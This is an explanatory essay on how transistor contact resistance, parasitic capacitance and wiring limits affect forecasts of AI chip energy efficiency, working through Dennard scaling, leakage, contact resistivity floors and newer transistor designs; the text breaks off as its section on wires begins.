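# Transistor contact and wiring limits and forecasts of AI hardware energy efficiency

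## The question, and how a chip spends energy

Engineers measure the energy efficiency of AI hardware in FLOP per joule. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. Training or running an AI model takes enormous numbers of them. A data centre has a limited supply of power, so FLOP per joule determines how much computing it can do. Efficiency has risen for decades, and many forecasts of AI extrapolate that trend.

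Part of the climb in energy efficiency came from making transistors smaller. Parasitics are the resistance and capacitance that come with a transistor's structure and wiring but do no switching. As transistors shrink, parasitics can account for a growing share of a chip's delay and energy use. Do forecasts of AI hardware efficiency rely on gains that parasitics will erode, and if so, how much should the forecasts be lowered?

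The case for lower forecasts has four premises: parasitics worsen as transistors shrink, this reduces the energy that each new generation of chips saves, AI forecasts assume the old savings, and nothing else makes up the loss. All four must be true, and the effects must be large enough to change a forecast.

### Transistors, wires and nodes

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current runs between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a short stretch of silicon called the channel. A thin insulating film separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate, and the voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. Almost all digital chips use CMOS, a technology that pairs two kinds of transistor. One kind connects a circuit's output to the supply voltage, which makes it a 1, and the other connects it to ground, which makes it a 0. Metal wires carry that output to the gates of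 the next transistors.

A capacitor is two conductors that hold charge across a gap. A gate behind an insulating film forms one, and so does a wire that runs beside other wires. The chip uses most of its energy charging these capacitors to turn a 0 into a 1 and discharging them to turn the 1 back into a 0. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count three main sources of dissipation in a CMOS processor: the switching of transistors, the capacitance of the interconnect (the wires and vertical links) and leakage through transistors that should be off. The list may look odd because it omits resistance, which turns electrical energy into heat.

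A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, such as N3 or N2 from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. By tradition, each node multiplies every length by about 0.7, which halves the area of a circuit. The number in a node's name used to be the length of the gate, but it no longer measures anything. Intel's 22-nanometre node of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates, according to *The Node Is Nonsense*, and IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* describes 7-nanometre transistors with 15-nanometre gates. EDACafe (2020) quotes the IRDS, the industry's long-range roadmap, as explaining that each node's name became 70% of the previous name. The names therefore can't be used to calculate how much energy a new node saves.

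Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at a peak of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt in FP16, a format with 16 bits per number. A watt is a joule per second, so at that peak the chip performs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, or one operation for about every 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Operations on numbers with fewer bits switch less circuitry, so a FLOP-per-joule figure is of little use unless the number format is given.

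### Switching energy

When a supply at a fixed voltage V fully charges an empty capacitor of capacitance C through a resistance R, it delivers a charge of CV at voltage V, and therefore an energy of CV². The capacitor stores only half of that energy, ½CV², because its own voltage rises from zero to V as it charges, so the charge enters at an average voltage of V/2. The resistance turns the other half into heat.

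The heat does not depend on R. The current starts at V/R and dies away exponentially, with time constant RC:

I(t) = (V/R) e^(−t/RC)

The heat is the integral of I²R over time:

(V²/R) × (RC/2) = ½CV²

The heat doesn't depend on R, since doubling the resistance halves the current and makes it last twice as long. Singh, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) give the full derivation in *From the Two-Capacitor Paradox to Electromagnetic Side-Channel Mitigation in Digital Circuits*, and add that a little of the lost energy can leave as radio waves, though the total loss stays at ½CV². When the circuit then connects the capacitor to ground, the ½CV² stored in it also turns to heat, so a full cycle uses CV² of energy. Measurements on a working circuit in *Active charge and discharge of a capacitor* (2025) agreed with the calculated heat for both charging and discharging.

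The H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, including the energy for fetching the numbers. At 0.7 volts, about the supply voltage of current chips, that is enough to charge and discharge roughly 1.5 picofarads of capacitance once.

This result holds only for a fixed supply voltage. If the supply instead ramps up slowly over a time T much longer than RC, the loss on charging falls to (RC/T)CV², which is proportional to R. Designers call this adiabatic logic. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) simulated small adiabatic circuits in a TSMC process and found an energy advantage over ordinary CMOS of up to about five times, at reduced clock speeds. Parasitic resistance would directly increase the energy lost in adiabatic AI chips, but it does not in ordinary CMOS, which charges from a fixed supply.

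### What resistance costs

Parasitic capacitance adds to the C in CV², so at a given voltage, ten per cent more total capacitance means ten per cent more switching energy. Parasitic resistance increases RC, the time the circuit needs to switch.

A designer can recover lost speed by using more energy. One way is to raise the supply voltage so that transistors deliver more current, but energy is proportional to the square of voltage, so going from 0.70 to 0.77 volts adds 21%. Another is to make the driving transistors larger. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) points out that larger transistors present more capacitance to whatever drives them, so this also takes more energy.

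The extra energy needed to make a circuit slightly faster depends heavily on its supply voltage. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues calculated that for a simple circuit at the 90-nanometre node, a small gain in speed at 1 volt took about ten times as much energy as the same gain at 0.7 volts, and about sixty times as much as at 0.55 volts. They also explain that two units at half speed do the same work as one at full speed and use less energy, provided the work can be divided. AI arithmetic divides very well, so an AI chip designer who loses some speed to resistance can accept the slower clock and add more circuits. This takes more silicon and money, but FLOP per joule need not fall much.

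There are two exceptions, where resistance increases energy use even if no one raises the voltage to regain speed. One is power delivery. The wires that bring current to the transistors carry it continuously, and no capacitor charges up to limit the loss, so the heat is I²R and grows with R. A chip that draws 700 watts at 0.7 volts takes 1,000 amperes, and at that current every 10 micro-ohms in the path wastes 10 watts.

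The other is leakage. Transistors that are off still pass a little current, and they pass it for as long as the clock cycle lasts. The energy per cycle is roughly

E = aCV² + I_leak × V × T

where a is the share of the capacitance that goes through a full charge and discharge in a cycle, and T is the length of the cycle. A slower circuit has a longer T and leaks more per operation. How much more? In a well-balanced design leakage power is about 30% of switching power, by the estimate that Horowitz and colleagues use. If resistance stretches the cycle by 10%, leakage per operation goes from 0.30 to 0.33 of the switching energy, and the total rises by a little over 2%. That is real but small, and quite unlike the effect of 10% more capacitance.

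So "parasitics waste energy" runs together two things that have to stay apart.

### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, shrinking saved far more energy than it does now. The recipe came from Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, a team of engineers at IBM. Reduce every length in the transistor by the same factor, reduce the voltages by that factor too, and raise the concentration of added impurities in the silicon to match. The electric fields inside keep their strength, and the transistor behaves as before at a smaller size. The team built devices with gate insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick, a fivefold reduction, and found that the current-voltage curves of the smaller ones lay almost on top of the others once they divided the axes by five. (They thought the exactness of the match on the current axis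 was luck.)

With a shrink factor of 0.7, a capacitor's area falls to 0.49 of its old value and the gap across it narrows to 0.7, so its capacitance falls to 0.49/0.7 = 0.7. Voltage also falls to 0.7. Switching energy is CV², so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 0.34. Each circuit switches in 0.7 of the time, so its power falls to 0.34/0.7, or about 0.49. Its area also falls to 0.49, so power per unit of area does not change. This is called Dennard scaling, and it means a chip of the same size can hold twice as many circuits, running 1.4 times as fast, without producing more heat.

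The table compares this with a shrink at constant voltage, using the rules for that case from *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006).

| After one shrink by 0.7 | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Switching energy (CV²) | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Switching time | 0.7 | 0.7 |
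| Power per circuit at full speed | 0.49 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area at full speed | 1 | 2 |
| Operations per joule | 2.9 | 1.4 |

In their 1974 scaling rules, Dennard and colleagues assumed that parasitic resistance was either negligible or unchanged by scaling. They knew this would not hold for wires. A wire with 0.7 times the length and 0.49 times the cross-section has 1.4 times the resistance, so its RC delay stays the same while the transistors around it get faster. They considered the problem minor in the chips of the day but expected it to become significant at line widths of about a micrometre. Contact resistance would later cause the same kind of problem.

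Industry never followed the recipe exactly. Horowitz and colleagues show from microprocessor data that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, and then fell roughly in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130-nanometre node. "The old savings" therefore did not reach a factor of 2.9 in every generation.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

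Parasitics did not end Dennard scaling. Leakage did.

A transistor turns on when its gate reaches the threshold voltage. Some current still flows below the threshold, because electrons in the source have a spread of thermal energies, and a few have enough to get over the barrier controlled by the gate, however high it is. The number that get over falls exponentially with the barrier's height, on a scale of kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts. Cutting the current by a factor of ten means raising the barrier by ln 10 (about 2.3) times that, or about 60 millivolts.

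The limit of 60 millivolts per decade assumes a perfect gate. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, multiplies it by a factor for how well the gate controls the barrier and gets about 80 millivolts for a practical transistor of the time. At 100°C, the same transistor needs nearly 100 millivolts. The formula does not include the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor does not help. Cooling it does, but the National Research Council judged that the power and cost of refrigeration usually far outweigh the gain.

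The recipe requires lowering the threshold voltage along with everything else, and each 100-millivolt reduction multiplies leakage by about ten. Thresholds started at around 800 millivolts, where leakage was so small that it could grow tenfold several times and still be negligible. Going from 800 to 200 millivolts multiplies it by about a million. By the 90-nanometre node, in the mid-2000s, leakage had become a noticeable part of total power use, and further cuts in threshold wasted more energy than they saved. Dennard and colleagues had identified the underlying problem in 1974, when they noted that behaviour below threshold does not scale.

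Lowering the supply voltage while holding the threshold fixed slows the circuit, because a transistor's current depends on the gap between the two. If the threshold is 0.3 volts and current is proportional to the gap, lowering the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 halves the switching energy but makes the circuit take about 22% longer. Lowering it to 0.5 volts cuts the energy to a quarter of its 1-volt level, but the circuit takes 75% longer than at 1 volt. Each further reduction of the same size slows the circuit more. Manufacturing variation adds to the problem, since a transistor whose threshold is slightly high loses a large part of a small gap.

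Dennard scaling ended more because further voltage cuts were a bad trade than because they were impossible, and the voltage has fallen slowly since. Taur expected the supply to settle at about 1 volt. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, an essay on the history and future of transistor design, gives 1.2 volts for around 2005 and says that later transistor shapes allowed lower voltages by giving the gate better control of the channel. The supply is now 0.7 volts, so it has fallen over two decades by about as much as Dennard scaling would have lowered it in a node and a half.

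### What a shrink still saves

With the voltage held fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 of their previous size saves 30% of switching energy, compared with the 66% it saved when voltage scaled down too. Operations per joule therefore rise by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.9. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC gave similar figures, with performance per watt rising by a factor of 2.8 per generation when voltage scaled and about 1.3 afterwards. More recently, Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC's N2 uses 24 to 35% less power than its predecessor, N3E, but N2 also changes the shape of the transistor, so shrinking may not account for all of the saving.

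Shrinking transistors saves more energy if the voltage also falls. A smaller transistor is faster, so a designer who does not need the extra speed can lower the voltage instead. Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected in 2006 that two generations of shrinking could cut energy per operation about sevenfold at constant speed. Smaller capacitance accounts for a factor of two, and most of the rest comes from lower voltage. Their projection was conditional, above all on manufacturers controlling variation in threshold voltage, and part of the benefit does not extend to long wires. The voltage reduction since then has taken far longer than two generations.

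Resistance harms efficiency most by limiting how far designers can lower the voltage. Lowering the voltage slows the chip, so designers need spare speed to do it, and higher resistance in the contacts and wires reduces that spare speed. The chip then misses an energy saving, even though it uses no more energy than the last one. Measuring the heat in a contact would not reveal this loss.

Parasitic capacitance reduces the saving more directly. The 30% saving assumes that all of the capacitance shrinks. Suppose that 40% of it (an invented figure) is parasitic and does not shrink. Total capacitance then falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4, or 0.82 of its old value, and the saving drops from 30% to 18%. Under Dennard scaling this would have mattered less, because the lower voltage alone would have halved the energy. The total saving would have been 60% instead of 66%.

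## Resistance and stray capacitance inside the transistor

Current enters a transistor through a metal plug, crosses into the silicon of the source, runs along the channel to the drain and leaves through a second plug. At each crossing between metal and silicon it meets contact resistance. A larger crossing gives the current more room, so the resistance R is inversely proportional to the area A:

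R = ρ/A

The constant ρ is the contact resistivity, measured in ohm-cm². It depends on the materials and how the manufacturer prepares them, and engineers use it to compare contacts of different sizes. The contact area depends on the size of the transistor and has been falling for decades.

### The barrier between metal and silicon

Metal and the silicon of a source or drain both conduct well, but the junction between them conducts poorly. Researchers at imec, a Belgian chip research centre, told Electronic Design that a break in the energy bands causes this. An electron in silicon can only have energies within certain ranges, and these do not line up with the energies of the electrons in the metal. To cross the junction, an electron must get past a step in energy called the Schottky barrier. In the simplest model, the barrier's height is the energy needed to pull an electron out of the metal,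 minus the energy an electron gives up when it enters silicon from outside. The junction also drives mobile electrons out of a thin layer of silicon beside the metal, and the thickness of this layer sets the thickness of the barrier.

Some electrons have enough thermal energy to pass over the barrier, but in modern contacts most tunnel through it. The probability of this quantum effect falls exponentially with the barrier's thickness, so manufacturers thin the barrier by doping the silicon heavily, which means adding impurity atoms that supply mobile charge. For a barrier of half a volt, the textbook formula gives a thickness of about 2.5 nanometres at 10²⁰ impurity atoms per cubic centimetre and 0.8 nanometres at 10²¹.

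For heavily doped silicon, Rodriguez (2025), in *Metal-Semiconductor Contacts*, a set of slides from the French laboratory CEA-Leti, gives the standard result:

ρ ∝ exp[(2√(εm)/ħ) × φ/√N]

Here φ is the barrier height, N the impurity concentration, ε the permittivity of silicon, m the effective mass of the electron and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Halving φ or quadrupling N halves the exponent.

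Both are hard. In practice, choosing a metal with a better-matched energy barely lowers the barrier, because electron waves from the metal leak into the silicon and defects at the surface trap charge, an effect called Fermi-level pinning. Doping is limited by how much phosphorus silicon can dissolve, which is only about 7 × 10²⁰ atoms per cubic centimetre, even at more than 950°C. A concentration of 10²¹ would already be 2% of the atoms in the crystal, according to an article on contact resistance at SemiWiki, a trade site.

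### What a smaller contact costs

A contact resistivity of 10⁻⁹ ohm-cm², or 100,000 ohm-square-nanometres, is close to the best that chipmakers now manage. At that resistivity, a contact 20 nanometres square has an area of 400 square nanometres and a resistance of 250 ohms. Shrinking the contact to 10 nanometres square raises its resistance to 1,000 ohms.

Razavieh, Zeitzoff and colleagues (2017), in *Scaling Challenges of FinFET Architecture below 40nm Contacted Gate Pitch*, give a total resistance of 200 to 400 ohms for a short, switched-on transistor with a channel one micrometre wide. Resistance is inversely proportional to channel width, so a channel 0.1 micrometres wide has 2,000 to 4,000 ohms. They would keep contact resistance to a tenth of the total, which is 200 to 400 ohms for the narrower channel. The larger contact is within that limit, but the smaller one, at 1,000 ohms, has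 two and a half to five times the limit, and the transistor has two such contacts.

The same engineers, from GlobalFoundries and IBM, studied FinFETs, in which the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. They found that the contact area fell by 75% between the 22-nanometre and 7-nanometre nodes, which quadruples the resistance at a fixed resistivity. They calculated that at the 2017 resistivity of 2 × 10⁻⁹ ohm-cm², the contacts of the 7-nanometre node were already over the limit.

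Later transistors worked anyway, because resistivity fell and chipmakers wrapped the metal around more of the source and drain. Contacts are still a smaller part of the problem than the alarm about them might suggest. Semiconductor Engineering's *Managing Parasitics For Transistor Performance* quotes an old estimate by Reza Arghavani of Lam Research, an equipment maker, that resistance outside the channel would overwhelm the channel's own resistance from the 32-nanometre node onwards. In a simulation of a 2-nanometre transistor by Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), reported in *Next Generation Gate-all-around Device Design for Continued Scaling Beyond 2 nm Logic*, the two largest resistances were the channel and the extension, the short stretch of silicon that joins the channel to the source or drain. The junction with the metal came next. Arghavani may still have been right, since the extension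 is outside the channel, but a better contact does not reduce the extension's resistance.

A second simulation allows a rough estimate of the contact's share of total resistance. In *Performance Evaluation of Low Temperature Source/Drain Epitaxy Process Targeting Contact Resistance Scaling* (2025), Vyas, Tatum and colleagues at Applied Materials, which sells equipment for making contacts, modelled a new way of growing heavily doped silicon and calibrated the model to the company's own measurements. In the n-type transistor, which conducts with electrons, the process cut contact resistance by 66% and total resistance by 14%, so the contact must have made up at most about 21% of the total. In the p-type transistor, which conducts with the gaps left by missing electrons, the cuts were 55% and 7%, so the contact's share was at most about 13%.

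Other figures look worse because they use different baselines. Rodriguez shows a simulation in which, at a contact resistivity of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ ohm-cm², the contact accounts for over 40% of the *external* resistance (everything outside the channel). The IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) estimated that series resistance of all kinds lowers a transistor's maximum current by 40% or more compared with an ideal transistor, which nobody can build. The useful quantity for a forecast is the change from one node to the next.

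### Dividing up the gate pitch

Contacts shrink because they have to fit between gates. The gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, divides as follows:

gate pitch = gate length + contact width + 2 × spacer thickness

The spacers are insulating walls that separate the gate from the contacts on either side. *IEDM 2022*, a report from a device conference by Jones (2023), gives a gate pitch of 45 nanometres for TSMC's N3 node. TSMC reached this pitch by trimming the gate, the spacers and the contacts.

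Each part resists further trimming. A gate that is too short loses control of the channel, and the transistor leaks. A narrower contact has more resistance. A thinner spacer brings the gate and the contact closer together, which raises the capacitance between them:

C = κε₀A/d

where A is the facing area, d the thickness of the spacer, ε₀ a constant of nature and κ a property of the insulating material, which is 1 for a vacuum and about 7 for silicon nitride, the traditional spacer.

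The IRDS expected the gate pitch to stop at 38 nanometres, with a gate of about 12 nanometres and a contact of about 14, which leaves 6 for each spacer. A manufacturer could shorten the pitch by another 2 nanometres, or about 5%, by narrowing the contact or the spacers. Taking 2 nanometres from the contact would raise its resistance by 17% (14/12). Taking 1 from each spacer would raise the capacitance between gate and contact by 20% (6/5). Either increase is too large to justify a 5% shorter pitch, which is why the roadmap has the pitch stopping at 38 nanometres.

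A spacer with a lower κ helps. At two-thirds of the old κ, it can be a third thinner without increasing capacitance. The IRDS projected a steady fall in κ and named air as a candidate because its κ is almost exactly 1. Results with air have been modest. A conference talk from about 2017, written up on SemiWiki, cites a demonstration in which air gaps lowered parasitic capacitance by 10 to 15%. Jones reports that TSMC tried both air gaps and a low-κ solid for N3 and found the solid better. The spacer has to survive the etch that opens the contact hole, and air offers little resistance to it.

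The IRDS assumed, for planning purposes, that total source and drain resistance per micrometre of transistor width would fall by 15% per node, with a node every two or three years. This is demanding because if contacts become 0.7 times as wide from gate to gate, their resistance per micrometre rises by 43% unless the resistivity falls. For their resistance to fall by 15%, resistivity has to fall by 40% at every node. The process that Applied Materials simulated would provide enough improvement for about a node and a half at that rate.

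According to the IRDS, the stray (parasitic) capacitance around the edges of the gate already exceeded the capacitance over the channel in 2020, and the ratio was rising. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) arrive at a lower share in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*. For a state-of-the-art transistor, they calculate a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads (64 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads) and a switching energy of 30 to 50 attojoules, where the upper end allows for parasitics. At 0.7 volts the gate alone accounts for 31 attojoules, so parasitics add at most 19, or just under 40% of the total. Both figures come from models, and the IRDS considered transistors within a circuit, where their surroundings add stray capacitance.

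If half of the capacitance were parasitic and did not shrink, the usual 30% saving per shrink would fall to 15%. This is close to a worst case, because the area where the gate and contact face each other usually shrinks with the transistor, which offsets part of the effect of a thinner spacer.

Chipmakers have mostly responded to the trade-off by no longer tightening the gate pitch. The 7-nanometre process that Razavieh and colleagues examined in 2017 had a gate pitch of 48 nanometres. N3 has a pitch of 45 nanometres, and Jones writes that its successor, N3E, is believed to have returned to a looser one to improve performance and yield. An experimental TSMC circuit of stacked transistors, which Semiconductor Digest described in 2024, had a pitch of 48 nanometres. If the pitch stays the same, contacts need not get narrower and spacers need not get thinner, so parasitic resistance and capacitance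 stop getting worse for this reason. But the energy savings from a further shrink are also lost, and measurements of resistance or capacitance don't show that loss.

### More voltage or more silicon

Contact resistance reduces a transistor's current mainly through the source. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), a project that reproduced published computational physics papers and checked their conclusions, explains why. A current I through a source contact of resistance R produces a voltage drop IR, which subtracts from the gate voltage acting on the channel. At 50 microamperes, the drop is 12.5 millivolts for the 250-ohm contact from the earlier example and 50 millivolts for the 1,000-ohm contact. With a 0.7-volt supply and a 0.3-volt threshold, the gate voltage can exceed the threshold by 400 millivolts, and the 1,000-ohm contact removes an eighth of that.

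A common approximation is that drive current is proportional to (V − 0.3)^1.3. By this formula, going from the larger contact to the smaller one reduces the current by about 12%. The discussion below uses 10% as a round figure.

The time a circuit needs to switch is proportional to the charge it has to move, CV, divided by the current:

delay ∝ V/(V − 0.3)^1.3

With 10% less current, the delay at 0.7 volts is 11% longer. A designer who wants the old speed back has to raise the voltage until the formula gives the old delay, which happens at about 0.764 volts. Since (0.764/0.7)² is 1.19, switching energy rises by 19%. (In reality slightly more, since the higher current loses more voltage in the contact.)

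Alternatively, the designer can keep the voltage the same, slow the clock by 10% and add 11% more circuits to do the same total work. Switching energy per operation stays the same, and only leakage rises. The table uses the same assumption as before, that leakage starts at 30% of switching energy.

| Making up for a 10% loss of drive current | Raise the voltage | Add silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 0.764 V | 0.7 V |
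| Clock speed | unchanged | 10% lower |
| Silicon area | unchanged | 11% more |
| Switching energy per operation | 19% more | unchanged |
| Leakage energy per operation | at least 9% more | 11% more |
| Total energy per operation | about 17% more | about 2.6% more |

AI chips can usually save energy by using more circuits and running them more slowly. Mamaluy and colleagues show that matrix multiplication makes up nearly all of the arithmetic in GPT-type models. Each entry of the resulting matrix is a sum of products that doesn't depend on the other entries, so it makes little difference whether a thousand circuits compute the entries quickly or 1,110 compute them a bit more slowly. Most ordinary software can't be spread across more circuits this way, because each step depends on the one before. Some AI work has the same difficulty. A language model generating text must finish each word-piece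 before starting the next, and a user waiting for an answer cares about the delay.

Without raising the voltage, a company that needed 10,000 chips now needs about 11,100, each with its own memory, packaging and network links, which also draw power. Splitting a job over more chips also means moving more data between them. Whether the extra chips are worthwhile depends on prices. A company that is short of chips and has power to spare will raise the voltage and accept the worse FLOP per joule. In the efficiency data, this financial decision would look the same as a physical limit.

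The arithmetic can be checked against the 2025 simulation by Vyas and colleagues, which modelled ring oscillators, loops of simple logic circuits that engineers use to measure speed. With the better contacts, the plain version ran 3% faster at the same voltage, or used 4% less power at the same speed (5% for a version with more complex circuits). In the delay formula, a 3% gain in speed allows the voltage to drop to 0.684 volts, which saves 4.5%.

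Removing more than half of the contact's resistance therefore cut a circuit's power by 4 or 5%. The shares worked out above suggest that removing all of it would save perhaps 7%. One full traditional shrink would halve the area of the contacts, which doubles their resistance if resistivity does not improve, and the circuit would then need roughly 7% more energy to keep its speed. Both 7% figures are rough extrapolations from one vendor's model of very small circuits, but they suggest that the effect is less than 10% per node.

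### Lower resistivity, and the floor beneath it

Contacts have run into limits before, and manufacturers changed the material each time. Rodriguez traces this history through silicides, the compounds that form when a metal reacts with silicon under heat. The low-resistance crystal form of titanium silicide became harder to produce as lines got narrower, so the industry moved to cobalt silicide beyond the 250-nanometre node. Cobalt silicide consumed too much silicon and left voids, so Intel switched to nickel silicide at 90 nanometres. With FinFETs, manufacturers returned to titanium, using a different process. The candidates to replace it are scandium for n-type transistors and niobium for p-type.

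*Nb Contacts for Thermally-stable High-performance Logic and Memory Peripheral Transistor* (2024) reports that niobium contacts cut parasitic resistance by 35% in working FinFETs. After four hours at 600°C, a treatment that memory chips need, the niobium contact's resistivity was about 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ ohm-cm², a third of the older contact's. That is low for a contact heated for that long, though the best unheated contacts are lower. Scandium is further from practical use. Vyas and colleagues name heat and compatibility with existing processes as the main obstacles to new silicides, and their own approach keeps the current metal and changes the doping.

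A new process grows the last layer of silicon-germanium at low temperature, with 2 × 10²¹ active boron atoms per cubic centimetre. The low temperature keeps the boron from spreading into the channel, where it would make the transistor leak. The conventional process, which implants the impurities, gives a contact resistivity of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ ohm-cm², and the new one lowers it below 10⁻⁹ ohm-cm² for p-type contacts.

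Laboratories reached such low contact resistivity much earlier. According to Semiconductor For You's *Imec achieves record-low source/drain contact resistivity for PMOS transistors* (2017), imec reported p-type contacts below 10⁻⁹, using gallium as the impurity and a nanosecond laser pulse to activate it. Eight years later, the conventional process in Applied Materials' comparison was still at 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, although the old international roadmap's target was 10⁻⁹ by 2023. A record on a test structure is evidently a poor guide to when a chip factory will achieve the same value on billions of transistors.

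There is also a floor that no choice of material can get under. Electrons behave as waves, and a junction of a given area has room for only so many independent wave patterns, or modes. Each mode conducts at most 2q²/h, where q is the electron's charge and h Planck's constant, which amounts to a resistance of about 12,900 ohms. More modes in parallel mean less resistance, so at low temperature

1/ρ = (2q²/h) × (modes per unit area)

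and at room temperature the count becomes an average over the energies of the electrons. *Generalized quantum limits of electrical contact resistance and thermal boundary resistance* (2025) derives one formula of this kind that covers contacts to wires, sheets and solid blocks.

*Effect of realistic metal electronic structure on the lower limit of contact* (Hegde and Bowen, 2014), a study from a Samsung laboratory, estimates the lower limit on contact resistivity for silicon. Hegde and Bowen counted the modes in n-type silicon doped to the limit of solubility, about two per square nanometre. Assuming an ideal metal with no barrier, they calculated a limit of 6 × 10⁻¹¹ ohm-cm². When they replaced the ideal metal with cobalt silicide, the limit stayed the same in one orientation of the crystals. In another, it rose to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ ohm-cm² because the metal had no electrons moving in the right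 directions to supply four of the six groups of modes in silicon.

The conventional process's resistivity is therefore about 25 times the ideal floor and five times the floor for that less favourable junction. Hegde and Bowen left out the barriers and defects in real contacts, which would raise the resistivity considerably. Razavieh and colleagues used a floor of about 10⁻¹⁰ and thought that reaching it might allow FinFETs with a gate pitch below 30 nanometres. Resistivity could plausibly fall by another factor of two or three. Repeating the whole improvement since 2013, when one research group based its projections on 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, looks implausible because it would take resistivity below the floor.

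### Wrapping, sheets and stacks

Another way to lower contact resistance is to enlarge the contact area. A wrap-around contact does this by covering the underside of the source and drain with metal as well as the top. In a 2023 simulation by Vyas and colleagues, this cut the transistor's total resistance by 8 to 11% and raised its current by 4 to 5%, but the circuit ran only 1% faster. Their circuit model includes added capacitance, some of which probably comes from the metal reaching further down beside the gate.

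In all of their results, the transistor improves more than the circuit. They also combined wrap-around contacts with four other changes: an extra channel layer, heavier doping, a wider extension, and metal plugs without the usual resistive lining. Together these cut total resistance by 47% and raised current by 54% in n-type and 68% in p-type transistors, but the circuit became only 18% faster. By the delay formula, a designer could use that speed gain to lower the voltage to about 0.62 V instead, saving roughly a fifth of the switching energy, minus the energy used by the added capacitance. Five separate manufacturing advances that nearly halve the resistance inside the transistor would therefore save about as much energy as one good process node.

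That simulation concerned nanosheet transistors, which have begun to replace FinFETs. The channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets of silicon. The gate surrounds each sheet completely, which gives it better control of the channel and allows it to be shorter. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* puts the practical minimum gate length at about 16 nanometres for a FinFET and 13 for a nanosheet, and the 3 nanometres saved can go to the contact or the spacers. The minimum may be lower still, since Semiconductor Digest reports that Intel showed a nanosheet transistor with a 6-nanometre gate in 2024. The drawback, according to the IRDS, is that the gaps between the sheets add stray capacitance without adding current.

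A variant called the forksheet puts an insulating wall between neighbouring n-type and p-type transistors, so they can sit closer together with less gate metal facing the contacts. Samavedam's imec presentation, *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, attributes a projected 10% performance gain to the lower stray capacitance.

After nanosheets, the industry plans to stack the n-type transistor on top of the p-type one, in a design called the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). Stacking saves area without a tighter gate pitch, which is useful when the pitch has stopped shrinking, and the shorter distances between circuits reduce wire resistance and capacitance. Inside the transistor, however, stacking makes parasitics worse, because a contact to the lower transistor has to go down past the upper one. The IRDS forecasts that such deep, narrow contacts will increase both resistance and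 the capacitance between gate and contact.

The heat used to make the upper transistor can also ruin the lower one. According to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), IBM built a silicon n-type transistor over a silicon-germanium p-type one whose gate remained stable above 900°C. The p-type transistor needed 70 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, close to the ideal 60. IBM has since announced a "0.7-nanometre" process called NanoStack, which More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) describes as part of the industry's move towards stacking. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs for adoption in the logic technology* presents simulations of how CFETs in general could be extended over several nodes. None of these results yet measures how much energy a stacked AI chip would save.

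### Channels one molecule thick

Silicon sheets thinner than about 5 nanometres conduct poorly because electrons scatter off the surfaces. Materials such as molybdenum disulphide (MoS₂) and tungsten diselenide (WSe₂) naturally form sheets a single molecule thick and keep much of their conductivity at that thickness. Even a very short gate can control such a thin channel, so gates shorter than 10 nanometres become practical and the pitch can shrink again.

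The p-type versions lagged behind but have improved quickly. TSMC reported a WSe₂ transistor that carried 400 microamperes per micrometre of width at 1 volt in the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Tip Sheet* (2025). By the end of the year, imec had reached 690 microamperes per micrometre, according to Semiconductor Today's *Imec presents record WSe2-based 2D-pFETs for extending logic technology roadmap* (2025).

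Contacts are the main obstacle for these materials, because a single layer has almost no room for the heavy doping that makes silicon contacts work. For channels this thin, engineers normalize contact resistance by width rather than area. *Improving Electric Contacts to Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2021) puts the quantum limit for MoS₂ below 10 ohm-micrometres and reports a best contact of about 480 ohm-micrometres. According to *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, the lowest published values for this family of materials are now around 50 to 200 ohm-micrometres, so contacts have improved a lot in five years.

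Contacts to two-dimensional transistors are not yet good enough. The same work took a published transistor design that had left out contact resistance and calculated how much each contact could have before the current fell below the roadmap's target. With a 6-nanometre gate, the limit was about 75 ohm-micrometres, which only the very best contacts meet, and shorter gates require even lower resistance. The tenth-of-the-total rule that Razavieh and colleagues applied to silicon gives a stricter limit of 20 to 40 ohm-micrometres.

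## Wires: delay, power delivery and the energy of moving a bit

After a signal leaves a transistor through its contact, it travels along metal wires to other transistors. An advanced chip has ten or more layers of wire above the silicon, connected by vertical links called vias. The lowest layers hold the thinnest wires, which connect neighbouring transistors. The wires at the top are many times thicker and carry power and long-distance signals.

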